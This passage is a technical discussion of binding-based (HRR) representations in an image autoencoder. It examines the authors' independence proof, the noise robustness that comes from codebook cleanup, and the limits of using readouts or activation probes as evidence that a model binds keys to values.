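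Velasquez Olivera and colleagues explain the result by arguing that the readings are nearly independent, so the encoder can adjust each value without disturbing the others. They prove that the dependence between readings is at most of the order of M²/(t⁴N), where t² is the variance of extra noise they assume in every component. Without this noise the proof fails, because all nine readings come from the same 512 numbers. Ignoring constant factors, the bound is small only if t² is well above M/√N, which is 0.4 here, whereas the components of the values have a variance of only 1/N, or 0.002. The proof therefore requires noise far stronger than the signal, so it does not show that the readings are independent in a usable model.

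Codewords also made the description robust to noise. When Velasquez Olivera and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the description, the HRR model and the model with a codebook but no binding both reconstructed images much better than the other three. These two performed similarly on most collections, which suggests that most of the protection comes from cleanup rather than binding. This is consistent with linear theory, in which noise as strong as the memory vector has the same effect as doubling the number of pairs from 9 to 18, and more than nine in ten readings of random codewords would still be right.

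Several design changes did not help or made the results worse, including learning the keys instead of fixing them, leaving the codebook at its random starting values, and using the unitary keys of Ganesan and colleagues. The result for unitary keys fits the theory, since these keys remove only about as much noise as one stored pair causes.

### What a successful readout proves

Velasquez Olivera and colleagues also tried to make the encoder's output z resemble a sum of bound pairs by penalising any departure from the expected length, mean and variance. A strong penalty tended to reduce disentanglement, and they set it to zero in the final model. As a result, only the rebuilt vector is certain to be a sum of bound pairs. Unbinding can be applied to any vector, so a useful reading from z does not prove that the encoder binds keys to values. The small network that cleans each reading may have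 learned to extract the information from some other format.

A probe that translates a language model's activations into bound vectors has the same problem. Researchers choose the keys and the codebook, then train the probe to produce the matching sum. If cleanup returns the right words, the activations contain enough information to identify them, but the binding may come from the probe rather than the model. The readout's accuracy also tests the capacity formula only for the probe's output, where researchers can make the codewords independent and the weights equal.

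Changing the representation gives stronger evidence than reading it. In the image model, replacing the codeword under one key with that from another picture usually changed one property of the reconstructed image and left the rest unchanged. That model's decoder had learned from sums of bound pairs. The equivalent test for a language model would subtract one supposed pair from the activations, add another, and check whether the model's answers change to match the new pair.
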